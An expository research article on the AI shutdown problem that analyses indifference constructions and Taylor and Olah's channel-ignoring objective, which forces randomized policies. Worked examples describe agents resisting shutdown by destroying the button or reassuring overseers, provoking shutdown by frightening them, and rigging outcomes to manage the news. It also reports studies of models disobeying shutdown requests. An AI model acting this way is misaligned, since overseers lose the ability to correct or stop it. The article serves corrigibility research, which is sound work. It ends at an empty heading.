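# Must corrigible agents randomize, and can overseers audit randomized behavior?

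## The shutdown problem and the kinds of random choice

A corrigible agent is an AI agent that accepts correction by its overseers, including shutdown, and does not try to prevent or provoke that correction. Researchers have proposed several designs for such an agent, and in some of them the agent decides by chance whether to keep working. Suppose an agent reconciles a company's accounts overnight. At some point it flips a coin and switches itself off if the coin lands tails. In the morning an overseer finds it off, with the accounts half done, although nobody had told it to stop. This single outcome is consistent with a corrigible agent working as designed, a broken agent, or an agent with a fixed stopping rule that nobody has noticed. The example raises the questions of why anyone would need to build an agent that flips the coin, and whether an overseer could ever verify the coin flip.

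### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the notion of corrigibility in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wrote that a corrigible agent should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent should repair it or at least report the damage. The agent should also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it rewrites itself or builds other systems.

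To have something small enough to formalize, they studied an agent with a single shutdown button. For almost any goal, an agent achieves more of it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to keep people away from the button. A simple program poses no such difficulty, since it cannot model its own off-switch. The trouble starts with an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or constructing a successor that has no button at all. Soares and colleagues set five desiderata for the agent's utility function, the function that scores outcomes and whose expected value the agent maximizes:

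1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down if the programmers press the button.
2. It must give no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It must give no incentive to press the button or otherwise cause the press.
4. It must give an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize its normal goal.

They knew of no design that met all five. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. From here on, "the shutdown problem" refers to this shorter version, which leaves out successors and repairs.

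### What shutdown should be worth to the agent

In the 2015 model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees whether they pressed it and acts again. If they don't press, the outcome is scored by the normal utility function, U_N. This is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they want a button because it may contain mistakes. If they do press, the outcome is scored by the shutdown utility function, U_S, which rewards shutting down. The probability that they press, p, may depend on the agent's first action. Before the agent sees whether they press, its expected utility is (1 − p) times the U_N it expects if they don't, plus p times the U_S it expects if they do.

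An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. An agent that just does its work gets 10 from U_N if nobody presses the shutdown button, and the overseers press it half the time. The agent could instead put effort into reassuring the overseers, which reduces U_N by 1 and cuts the press probability to 0.1, or put the same effort into alarming them, which raises the probability to 0.9. The last three columns give the agent's expected utility when a successful shutdown is worth 2, 10 or 20.

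| First action | U_N if nobody presses | Press probability | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just work | 10 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| Reassure the overseers | 9 | 0.1 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Alarm the overseers | 9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent makes a sacrifice to prevent the press when shutdown is worth 2, and to provoke one when shutdown is worth 20. It leaves the overseers alone only when shutdown is worth close to 10, so that both branches are worth about the same. The exact limits are 7.75 and 10.25, and the lower one agrees with the threshold that Soares and colleagues derive in their first theorem. If reassuring or alarming the overseers required a sacrifice of only 0.1 instead of 1, the range would narrow to between 9.775 and 10.025.

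None of this is specific to AI. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* makes the same point with a gambler who has an even chance of winning $100 or $10. The gambler should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if the chance of winning it rises to three in four, because the expected winnings rise from $55 to $70. If both outcomes paid $100, the gambler would have no reason to pay to shift the odds.

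An indifference construction designs the agent's objective so that the agent gains nothing by making the press more or less likely. Fixing the shutdown payoff at 10 would achieve this in the table, but a real agent's prospects change as it works, and an unexpected gain under U_N would again give it a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore examined adding a correction term to U_S that keeps the two branches equal in value, but this creates other problems. A different construction holds the press probability fixed in the agent's calculation, which can make the coin unavoidable.

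Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the view that an agent should be equally averse to preventing and causing its own shutdown. The paper drops the ban on causing shutdown because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. That is reasonable in catastrophic cases, but as a general rule it would allow an easy and bad solution, which is to reward the agent too much for shutting down. The agent in the last column of the table never resists the button, but it spends its effort on frightening its overseers, and Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might do harm on purpose to get them to press it. Thorstad's version still requires the agent to pursue its goals competently, which counts indirectly against this behavior.

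### Policies that use a coin and policies that do not

A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in every situation it can face. A deterministic policy, which game theorists call a pure strategy, always takes the same action in the same situation. A mixed policy draws its action from a probability distribution, and its support is the set of actions with positive probability. At the moment of the coin flip, the accounting agent's support contains two actions, carrying on and switching off. An agent that carries on 99 times in 100 and otherwise switches off has the same support, so an overseer can't learn from the support how likely each action is, only which actions are possible.

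An episode is one run of the agent from start to finish. The overseer in the morning has seen one episode. (Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call a single run a "mini-episode", because in their training method the reward for a run depends on the runs before it.)

Whether an agent counts as randomizing depends on what "the same situation" means. Two nights that look identical to the overseer may differ in some detail that the agent's policy responds to, so a deterministic agent can behave differently on each. At least four different things can lead the overseer to see an agent that sometimes keeps working and sometimes stops.

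**A mixture that the objective requires.** Some objectives have no deterministic solution. The most relevant example here is a rule that Chris Olah thought of and Jessica Taylor helped to formalize, in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. The rule scores each action while holding the probability that the shutdown button is pressed fixed at the value the agent's own policy produces. In their illustration, the agent can shut down at once, press the button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which the humans press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If the agent takes any one of these actions with certainty, the press becomes either certain or impossible, and with its probability fixed at that value, some other action scores higher. Only a mixture of shutting down at once and making ten paperclips is optimal under the rule, and the agent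 must mix them with specific odds to remain optimal.

**Random choice that expresses a lack of preference.** Thornley and colleagues define preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them by chance. They think this matches ordinary usage, since most people would say that someone who picks X 60% of the time has no preference between the two. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown, which by this definition means they choose between the two by chance. The odds matter much less than they do under Taylor and Olah's rule. Training aims for an even split, but a moderately lopsided one still counts as a lack of preference.

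**Sampling noise in a language model.** A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program then draws one at random. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. The same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two occasions, even if nobody designed it to. *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) reports results for four models on 500 written tasks in which the model chose between an earlier and a later shutdown. The randomness of the choice was measured in bits, where 0 means that the model always chose the same time and 1 means an even split. Before any special training, and at an ordinary temperature of 1, Qwen3-14B scored 0.231 and the other three models at most 0.118, so sampling noise rarely changed the decision. After training for random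 choice, the four scored between 0.648 and 0.880.

Raising the temperature did not close the gap. Cullen and colleagues separately tested whether the untrained Qwen model would give something up to influence its shutdown time. At a temperature of 1.6, the rate at which it did so changed by at most about two percentage points, and at 2.0 more than a third of its answers were unreadable. They concede that no temperature they tried made the model as random as their training did, so the comparison is imperfect. The trained models' random choices are also produced by token sampling. They differ from noise in where the probabilities came from, which an overseer cannot see from the answers alone.

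**A deterministic choice driven by something the observer does not see.** A model that always picks the first option listed will seem to choose at random, with equal odds, if the experimenter shuffles the list and ignores the order when counting. In October 2026, Cullen and colleagues reported that option order had partly driven some of their earlier results. They reran the experiments, comparing answers given under one fixed order with answers split evenly between two orders. If order were the cause, the apparent randomness would largely vanish under a fixed order. It fell by at most 0.06 bits in the trained models, so nearly all of it was truly random choice.

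Hidden causes can be deliberate. Game theorists call it purification when deterministic choices that depend on a small private signal reproduce a mixed policy's overall frequencies. The coin itself may also be less random than it looks, because a computer usually gets its random numbers from a generator whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Someone who has the seed could predict the accounting agent's coin flip before the night begins.

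### Before the press and after it

The random choices at issue, such as the accounting agent's coin flip, all happen before anyone presses the button. After a press, the designs aim to make shutdown certain. Soares and colleagues prove that under their construction an agent that observes a press will act purely to maximize U_S, and in Thornley's model the agent shuts down immediately.

Taylor and Olah's rule needs a qualification. In a ten-step version of the paperclip game, Taylor reported optimal policies that keep making paperclips after the press, and could not find a stable alternative rule that stopped this. A commenter on the same post reanalyzed the game with policies that can react to the button, and found that shutting down after a visible press scores better than anything else. The commenter seems to be right about this game, since U_S counts the steps the agent spends off, and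 each further paperclip means one fewer such step.

A related worry is that agents trained to choose at random between earlier and later shutdown might also resist shutdown at random. Thornley and colleagues answer that every option a competent agent faces in the real world leaves some chance of stopping early and some chance of stopping late. Resisting usually has some drawback, and an agent with no preference between early and late shutdown has no reason to accept it. They call this argument plausible but somewhat speculative.

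Unreliable obedience after a stop request is different from these designs. It fails the first desideratum, and current models show it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent sessions and gave the models a way to verify that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, no model complied in every scenario. Qwen 3.8 27B did worst, failing to comply in 11.7% of tests on a set of command-line tasks. Its failure rate varied with how far the session had run, from 21.6% near the start to 2.9% near the end, so it was not choosing at random with a fixed probability. Most of the drop coincided with fewer replies that called the request suspicious.

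## When an indifference construction has no deterministic solution

Soares and colleagues reject penalizing an agent for tampering with its shutdown button, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalty doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is sure to fail. Taylor and Olah's rule, a channel-ignoring objective, removes that reason by holding the probability of a button press fixed, so the agent expects no benefit from deceiving its overseers or blocking the button. Under this rule, however, the agent sometimes has to choose at random.

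### The objective

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* states the rule in terms of three quantities. A is the agent's action. B is the channel whose influence the agent should ignore, which here means whether anyone presses the shutdown button. C is the outcome, and U(C) is its utility. Let d and d′ be two probability distributions over the agent's actions. Then

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

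The sign ~ means "drawn from", and E is the expected value. The notation do(A) means that someone sets A from outside, as in an experiment, instead of observing it. The formula uses two draws of the agent's action. The first, A, comes from d and only determines how likely a press is. The second, A′, comes from d′ and produces the outcome, given whether the button was pressed. Because the draws are independent, A′ has no influence on B.

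A distribution d is optimal if no d′ has v_d(d′) > v_d(d). Such a d is a fixed point, meaning that no other distribution scores higher when the press probability is held at the value d produces.

This condition keeps the agent's beliefs about the button consistent with its actual behavior. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* considers a looser rule, which needs no fixed point because it computes the press probability from a distribution over actions that the designers specify in advance. But a comment under the note points out that if the specified behavior never provokes the humans, the agent will be sure that no press is coming and will put no effort into checking the button.

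The "do" in front of B also matters. Another comment under the note imagines an agent that enters a lottery and arranges for someone to press the button if it loses. The agent wins in every case without a press, so it would rate this plan very highly if it conditioned on "no press". The plan doesn't work under Taylor and Olah's formula, because setting B to "no press" from outside doesn't affect the lottery draw.

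### Four actions and no stable choice

In the four-action paperclip game, the agent's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button. After a press, its utility is 10 if it had shut down at once, 5 if it had pressed the button first, and 0 for the other two actions. The last column shows how the agent scores each action when it assigns probability p to a press.

| Action | Does a press follow? | Utility without a press | Utility with a press | Score |
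|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 | 5p |
| Make ten paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 | 10(1 − p) |
| Destroy the button, make nine | No | 9 | 0 | 9(1 − p) |

None of the four actions is a fixed point, because each leads to a value of p at which another action scores higher. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so p is 0, and shutting down scores 0 while making ten paperclips scores 10. If it always makes ten paperclips, p is 1, and making them scores 0 while shutting down at once scores 10. If it always presses the button, p is also 1, and pressing scores 5 while shutting down at once scores 10. If it always destroys the button, p is 0, and destroying it scores 9 while making ten paperclips with the button intact scores 10.

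The two tampering actions can't be part of a mixed solution either. Destroying the button scores less than making ten paperclips at every p below 1, and at p = 1 both score less than shutting down. Pressing the button scores less than shutting down at every p above 0, and at p = 0 both score less than making paperclips. The objective therefore rules out tampering, as its designers wanted. The remaining actions, shutting down at once and making ten paperclips, tie at p = ½, where each scores 5. A press always follows the paperclips and never follows an immediate shutdown, so the press probability is ½ only if the agent makes paperclips exactly half the time.

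The agent now expects a utility of 5 but actually gets 0. It treats the press as independent of its action, so it counts a quarter chance of shutting down with the button pressed and a quarter chance of making ten paperclips without a press, each worth 10. In every real episode, it either shuts down without a press or makes ten paperclips with one, and both outcomes are worth 0. An ordinary expected utility maximizer would destroy the button and get 9.

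U does not measure everything the overseers care about, so the true return of 0 may understate how well they do. They still get ten paperclips in half of the episodes, and their button keeps working. But the inflated estimate could mislead the agent when it has another option. If there were a fifth action, such as handing the task to a person, that was worth 4 whether or not a press followed, the agent would reject it because it estimates that flipping its coin is worth 5. It would then keep flipping the coin, for a true return of 0.

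### When two actions force a coin flip

Ordinary expected utility maximization never requires randomizing. A mixed policy's expected utility is an average over its actions, so the best of those actions does at least as well. Soares and colleagues can therefore define their agent's choice as the action with the highest expected utility. This argument fails under the channel-ignoring objective because each action's score depends on the policy. The action that scores highest at one press probability may change that probability once the agent adopts it.

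A game with two actions is enough to work out when that happens. Let working bring a press with probability α, and stopping with probability β. Let working be worth N if no press follows, and stopping be worth S if one does, with both N and S positive and the other two combinations worth nothing. At press probability p, working scores N(1 − p) and stopping scores Sp. They tie at the threshold

p* = N/(N + S).

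Below p* working scores higher, and above it stopping does. An agent that always works makes the press probability α, so always working is a fixed point if α is at most p*. An agent that always stops makes it β, so always stopping is a fixed point if β is at least p*. Both fail, and the agent has no deterministic solution, exactly when

α > p* > β.

It must then hold the press probability at p*. If it works with probability x, the press probability is xα + (1 − x)β, and equating this with p* gives

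x = (p* − β)/(α − β).

In the paperclip game, α is 1, β is 0 and both payoffs are 10, so p* and x are both ½. Only differences in payoff matter, so if the other two combinations have nonzero payoffs, N is the payoff from working minus the payoff from stopping when there is no press, and S is the payoff from stopping minus the payoff from working when there is one.

| Press rate if it works (α) | Press rate if it stops (β) | N | S | Threshold (p*) | Solution |
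|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Works half the time |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Works 57% of the time |
| 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Always works |
| 0.02 | 0 | 10 | 990 | 0.01 | Works half the time |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Always stops |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | Always works, always stops, or works half the time |

So an agent with this objective has to randomize only if the overseers press more often when it works than when it stops, and p* lies between the two rates. The second condition is hard to meet when presses are rare. For example, if overseers press in 2% of working episodes and never otherwise, "always work" remains a stable solution unless a successful shutdown is worth more than 49 times as much as successful work.

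When N and S are equal, the agent needs to randomize only if the overseers would press in more than half of the episodes in which it works. This is awkward because the agent still sometimes does work that the overseers would usually want to stop. In the second row of the table, it does the work in 57% of episodes, although the overseers would want to stop it four times out of five.

The agent overestimates its expected utility only when it has to mix. The overestimate is (α − p*)(p* − β)(N + S)/(α − β), which is about 3.4 in the second row, so an agent that expects 5 gets about 1.6 on average. Under a deterministic policy, the agent uses the press probability that its action actually produces, so its score equals its true expected utility.

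In the last row, overseers are quicker to press when the agent is idle, perhaps because they assume an idle agent is broken. In this case, the objective has three solutions and does not determine which one the agent adopts.

A deterministic solution also exists whenever the agent's action doesn't affect whether the button is pressed, but it can be a bad one. One commenter on Taylor and Olah's post described a game in which the agent watches a fair coin toss and then makes a paperclip or a staple, after which someone presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 10 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 8 if it isn't, and every other outcome is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, which averages 9. But the objective treats the press as independent of both the toss and the action. It therefore scores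 the sensible policy at 4.5 and making paperclips every time at 5, so the agent always makes paperclips.

The commenter was worried about real shutdowns. If people are visibly reaching for the button, it might be good for an agent to start winding down before they press it, but this objective gives it no reason to.

### Ten steps and a correction

In each step of Taylor's ten-step version, the agent may make a paperclip, shut down for good, press the button, or destroy the button. The humans press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, and the agent can see when they do. Utility is the number of paperclips if the button is never pressed, and otherwise the number of steps the agent spends shut down.

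Four deterministic policies fail here for much the same reasons as in the short game. Taylor proposes making seven paperclips half the time and eight the other half, then shutting down. The humans then press in half of all episodes. If we treat this probability as independent of the policy, the agent averages 7.5 paperclips without a press and 2.5 steps off with one, for a score of 5. Taylor took this to be the best possible score at that press probability.

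It isn't, as the comments under the post show. One comment extended the answer to every policy that makes fewer than eight paperclips half the time and eight or more the other half. A reply pointed out that none of these policies uses the agent's ability to watch the button. Suppose the agent makes eight paperclips and then looks. If the humans have pressed the button, it shuts down for the two remaining steps and gets 2. If they haven't, it makes two more paperclips and gets 10. At a press probability of one half, its expected score is 6, which beats 5.

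The next comment conceded the point and reworked the game with policies that always shut down after a visible press. The agent then chooses only how many paperclips to make if no press comes. At press probability p, a plan to make n paperclips scores 10p + (1 − 2p)n for n up to 8. A plan to make nine scores 9 − 7p, and a plan to make all ten scores 10 − 8p. Shutting down at once (n = 0) scores 10p, which ties with making ten at p = 5/9. Below that value, making ten is best, but then a press would be certain. Above it, shutting down at once is best, but then no press would ever come. The agent must therefore plan to make ten paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down at once with probability 4/9.

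This answer is right. At p = 5/9, both plans score about 5.6, while making nine paperclips scores 5.1 and making eight scores 4.7. The two-action formula gives the same value. Without a press, making ten beats stopping at once by 10. With a press, stopping at once beats making ten by 8, because the agent spends ten steps off instead of two. So p* = 10/(10 + 8) = 5/9. The true expected utility is 10/9, or about 1.1, because the agent obeys the press when it comes and then spends two steps off.

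### Why a solution always exists

Taylor and Olah can guarantee that their objective has a solution because they allow mixed policies, which lets them use Kakutani's fixed point theorem. The best responses to a distribution d are the distributions d′ that maximize v_d(d′). Every d has at least one best response, and any mixture of best responses to d is also a best response, because the score of a mixture is the average of the scores of its parts. The best responses also have a closed graph, which means roughly that if a sequence of policies and a sequence of their best responses each approach a limit, the second limit is a best response to the first. For distributions over a finite set of actions, the theorem implies that when these conditions hold, some d is a best response to itself.

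With two actions, we can draw this as a graph, with the agent's probability of working on the horizontal axis and the best response to it on the vertical axis. In a game that has only a randomized solution, the best response is "always work" on the left, where presses are rare, and "always stop" on the right. At one point in between, the two actions tie and every mixture is a best response, so the graph has a vertical segment there that joins the top to the bottom. The diagonal, where the policy equals its own best response, must cross that segment. Deterministic policies are at the two ends of the horizontal axis, and the crossing lies between them.

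The standard proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own) works the same way. A comment under the post reduces the problem to a children's game. The agent outputs 0 or 1, an antagonist who sees the output copies it, and the agent scores a point only if the two differ, so it never scores. Yet under the channel-ignoring objective, a 50–50 mixture is optimal and appears to have a value of one half.

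Taylor notes that finding a solution will usually be hard in practice. But an agent that gets the probabilities slightly wrong does not lose much. If it makes paperclips 51% of the time in the four-action game, its policy falls short of the best response by about 0.1, compared with 10 for an agent that always makes them.

In a finite game, a program that solves for Nash equilibria will find a solution, and so will a reflective oracle. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with agents that reason about themselves or one another. An ordinary program that tries to predict its own output by running itself never finishes. A reflective oracle is an idealized device that answers questions such as "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than one half?", even about programs that consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly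 one half, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep all its answers consistent.

Suppose the agent in the paperclip game asks the oracle whether making paperclips scores higher than shutting down, given the policy it is about to follow, and then acts on the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, a press would be certain, so the correct answer would be no. If it always answered no, a press would be impossible, so the correct answer would be yes. The oracle can be consistent only if the two options score equally and it answers yes half the time. The randomness then comes from the oracle, and the agent's own program does not randomize.

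### After the coin has landed

The main objection is that an agent that reapplies the objective after flipping its coin will want to switch, whichever way the coin lands. If the result is "make ten paperclips", the agent now knows what it is about to do, so it knows that a press will follow. With p equal to 1, making paperclips then scores 0 and shutting down at once scores 10, so it prefers to shut down. If the result is "shut down", it knows that no press will follow and prefers to make paperclips.

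Philosophers know this predicament from a problem Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death wrote down the city weeks ago, based on a highly reliable prediction of his choice. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, Death's location is already settled, so the man should go to the city where he thinks Death is less likely to be. But once he decides on Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death is there and a reason to stay in Damascus. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* calls this an infinite loop, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the traditional solutions to such problems as unstable.

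The usual way out of the loop is a mixture. In a version of the story in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), fleeing carries a small cost, and a causal decision theorist named Carl settles on a 50.05% probability of being in Damascus, which is the result if survival is worth 1,000 times the cost of the trip. Since Death will be wherever Carl is, Carl also gives a 50.05% probability to Death being in Damascus. But when he imagines staying, he still uses 50.05% for Death being there, as if Death's location were independent of his own. v_d(d′) has the same structure, because A and A′ come from the same distribution at the optimum but vary independently.

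*Functional Decision Theory* counts this mismatch between Carl's beliefs and his hypotheticals as evidence against causal decision theory. The objection is weaker against Taylor and Olah. Causal decision theory is supposed to describe rational choice, so it is a problem for the theory if it makes Carl reason as though he had an even chance of escape. The channel-ignoring objective isn't meant to describe rational choice. The agent's action does affect the button, but its designers want the agent to calculate as if it did not.

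Other philosophers see nothing wrong with a solution that needs a mixture. Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, which *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (Skyrms 1990) informally explains as being optimal if chosen. A fixed point of the channel-ignoring objective passes a test of this kind, applied to policies. Some decision problems have no ratifiable act unless the agent can randomize. Harper (1986) argues that this does not count against requiring ratifiability, just as the need for mixed strategies in zero-sum games does not count against requiring an equilibrium.

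The dispute is partly about what a mixture is. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) reports that James Joyce's and Frank Arntzenius's versions of causal decision theory prescribe fleeing with probability 0.474 when Death predicts correctly 99% of the time. The calculation is of the same kind as the two-action formula, with Death's accuracy in place of the overseers' habits. In Joyce's framework, the agent can choose the mixture, provided it has a chance device to pick the final act. In Brian Skyrms and Simon Huttegger's framework, only the two pure acts are available, and an agent whose deliberation ends at 0.474 is undecided. A computer agent can always be given a random number generator, so it can choose a mixture in Joyce's sense, but having the generator does not oblige it to follow the result.

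Randomizing can help a traveler escape Death, but it doesn't help an agent facing a shutdown button. Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with death* presents a variant in which the traveler can pay a small fee to let a coin that Death cannot predict choose the city. Tossing the coin cuts the chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2, yet paying for it seems irrational under causal decision theory, because a completely undecided traveler already believes that each city offers an even chance of survival. The coin helps because Death has to commit to a city before the coin lands. In the paperclip game, the humans press the button after they see what the agent did, so randomizing gains the agent nothing in true expected utility and only makes its calculation self-consistent.

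A defender of the objective can answer the after-the-draw objection by saying that the agent chooses a policy rather than an act. A comment under Taylor and Olah's post states the rule this way for games with several steps: the agent compares whole policies at the press probability that its own policy produces. The agent then carries out the policy by flipping the coin and acting on the result, with no further decision to make. Even if it does reconsider, its policy is still the half-and-half one, and at a press probability of one half it has no reason to switch. This reply works, but it requires the agent to ignore what it knows about how the coin landed. The same blindness made the agent in the staple game ignore a toss it could see.

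In the ten-step game, the outcome depends heavily on whether the agent commits to its first draw. An agent that draws once at the start makes eight or more paperclips in 56% of episodes. A second agent has the same objective, payoffs and overseers, but it reapplies the objective and draws again before each paperclip, treating each draw as final. After m paperclips, the two-action formula has it continue with probability (10 − m)/(18 − 2m), which rises from 5/9 at the start to ¾ before the eighth paperclip. To make the eighth paperclip, it must draw "continue" eight times in a row, which has a probability of 5/256. It therefore gets that far in about 2% of episodes and shuts down early in the rest. For an agent that replans as it works, the objective doesn't determine the odds until someone specifies when the agent draws and whether it may draw again.

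It is also unclear why the agent should randomize with the right probabilities. When the two actions tie, every mixture of them scores the same, so the scores give no reason to prefer a probability of five-ninths to one-tenth. Only the requirement that the policy be a fixed point determines the probability. Game theorists face the same question about ordinary mixed strategies, and John Harsanyi's purification theorem is one answer.

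Commitment also doesn't help if the overseers respond to the randomizing itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds a sister to the Damascus story. Death now predicts correctly only 60% of the time, but his sister kills the traveler at once if he is unsure what he will do. Neither pure act is ratifiable, and the sister rules out staying undecided, so the problem has no equilibrium. Schwarz suspects that the traveler should just pick one of the cities, but he is unsure what a theory should say about such problems.

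In a variant of the shutdown game, the overseers can read the agent's policy, and they press the button whenever the agent works or its policy includes any randomization. If the agent always works, or randomizes at any odds, the overseers press the button and the agent would rather always stop. If it always stops, they don't press the button and it would rather work. The objective therefore has no solution, deterministic or randomized. Kakutani's theorem does not apply because the probability of a press jumps as soon as the policy includes any randomization, whereas in Taylor and Olah's formula the press depends only on the action the agent takes.

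## Deterministic alternatives and what each gives up

Under the channel-ignoring objective, the agent flips a coin because it must meet two demands. The press probability it uses must match how often its own policy leads to a press, and it must score every action with that same probability so that it takes no credit for changing it. In the two-action game, no deterministic policy can meet both demands if α > p* > β, where α and β are the press rates after working and after stopping, and p* is the press probability at which the two actions tie.

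The proof has two cases. If the agent always works, it must score both actions with α, which is above p*, so stopping scores higher. If it always stops, it must score both with β, which is below p*, so working scores higher. A designer therefore has to give up accuracy, let the agent take credit, or accept a random choice. Taylor and Olah accept the last.

### Taking credit for influencing the button

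An ordinary expected utility maximizer scores each action using the probability that the action will lead to a button press, so in the four-action paperclip game it destroys the button. Its beliefs are accurate and its policy is deterministic, but it is not corrigible, and overseers want a button so that they can correct agents like it.

### Correcting the payoff after a press

Soares and colleagues keep the ordinary maximizer and change what it maximizes. If nobody presses the button, the agent gets U_N as before. After a press it gets U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

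f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is then E[U_N | no press; a] with or without a press, so the probability of a press cancels out. The agent therefore chooses its first action as if it were certain that no press would come, even if it knows exactly how likely one is.

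Soares and colleagues prove that this agent won't accept any loss in expected U_N given no press in order to change the probability of a press. But the correction creates an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose that U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a robot arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The absence of a press would then imply heads, so the expected U_N given no press would be 10, and the correction would raise the agent's utility when the button is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, and would do so even if the arm reduced U_N by 4, because 6 is still more than 5.

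The arm is harmless, but an agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button for it. If the programmers tend to press the button after something the agent considers very good news, the agent also gains by changing that tendency.

In the four-action game, the correction is undefined for two of the actions. If the agent makes ten paperclips or presses the button itself, a press is certain, so "U_N given no press" is undefined. The other two actions are shutting down at once, which scores 0, and destroying the button, which scores 9. If the agent considers only those, it destroys the button. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that the humans forget to press, making ten paperclips scores 10 and becomes the best action. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it rounds a tiny probability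 down to zero.

### Setting the button by hand

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve the news problem. The agent would replace "given no press" with do(no press), which directly sets the button to "not pressed" and so provides no evidence about the coin.

One design of this kind fully compensates the agent when the button is pressed. The agent gets the U_N it could still have expected at that point with the button set to "not pressed". If the coin has already landed tails, that is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching, and is the worse choice if the work of building it reduces utility by any amount.

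Another design uses a fixed assumed press probability, q, which the designers choose. The agent scores each action as

(1 − q) × (U_N with the button set to "not pressed") + q × (U_S with the button set to "pressed").

Full compensation leads to the same first action as q = 0. The looser rule in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* is also in this family and derives q from prespecified behavior.

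A comment under *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* proposes a weighted sum of the two utilities, each evaluated with the button set by hand to the matching position. The weights reflect how worried the designers initially are that they will need to shut the agent down. Once the button's state is settled, the agent switches to the utility that applies. The commenter calls this "causal utility mixing" and presents it as a much simpler relative of Taylor and Olah's rule. Dividing the sum by the total weight gives the fixed-probability rule, with equal weights corresponding to q = ½.

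The table gives each rule's scores in the four-action game, with the channel-ignoring objective for comparison.

| Rule | Shut down at once | Press, then shut down | Make ten paperclips | Destroy button, make nine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maximization | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | Destroys the button |
| Conditional correction (2015) | 0 | Undefined | Undefined | 9 | Destroys the button, or makes ten if a press is not quite certain |
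| Full compensation at the press | 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Makes ten |
| Fixed press probability of 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 8.1 | Makes ten |
| Sum of both utilities, button set by hand | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9 | Shuts down or makes ten (tie) |
| Channel-ignoring objective | 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 4.5 | Must mix shutting down and making ten equally |

Under all three rules that set the button by hand and don't require a mixture, the agent leaves the button alone. Under full compensation, or with q at 0.1, the agent makes ten paperclips in every episode and the humans press the button every time. The sum produces a tie between the same two actions that the channel-ignoring objective mixes, but here the agent can pick one and stay with it. Giving U_S 10% more weight breaks the tie so that the agent always shuts down, and giving it 10% less makes the agent always choose paperclips. The designers therefore have to decide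 how many paperclips a successful shutdown is worth.

Choosing q more carefully can't make it accurate in the cases where the three properties conflict. If q is below p*, the agent works, and the true press rate is α, which is above p*. If q is above p*, the agent stops, and the true rate is β, which is below p*. Either way, the agent's own choice puts the true rate on the other side of the threshold from the assumed one. (At q = p* the actions tie, and only the right mixture would make the assumption true.)

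### No effort spent on preparing for shutdown

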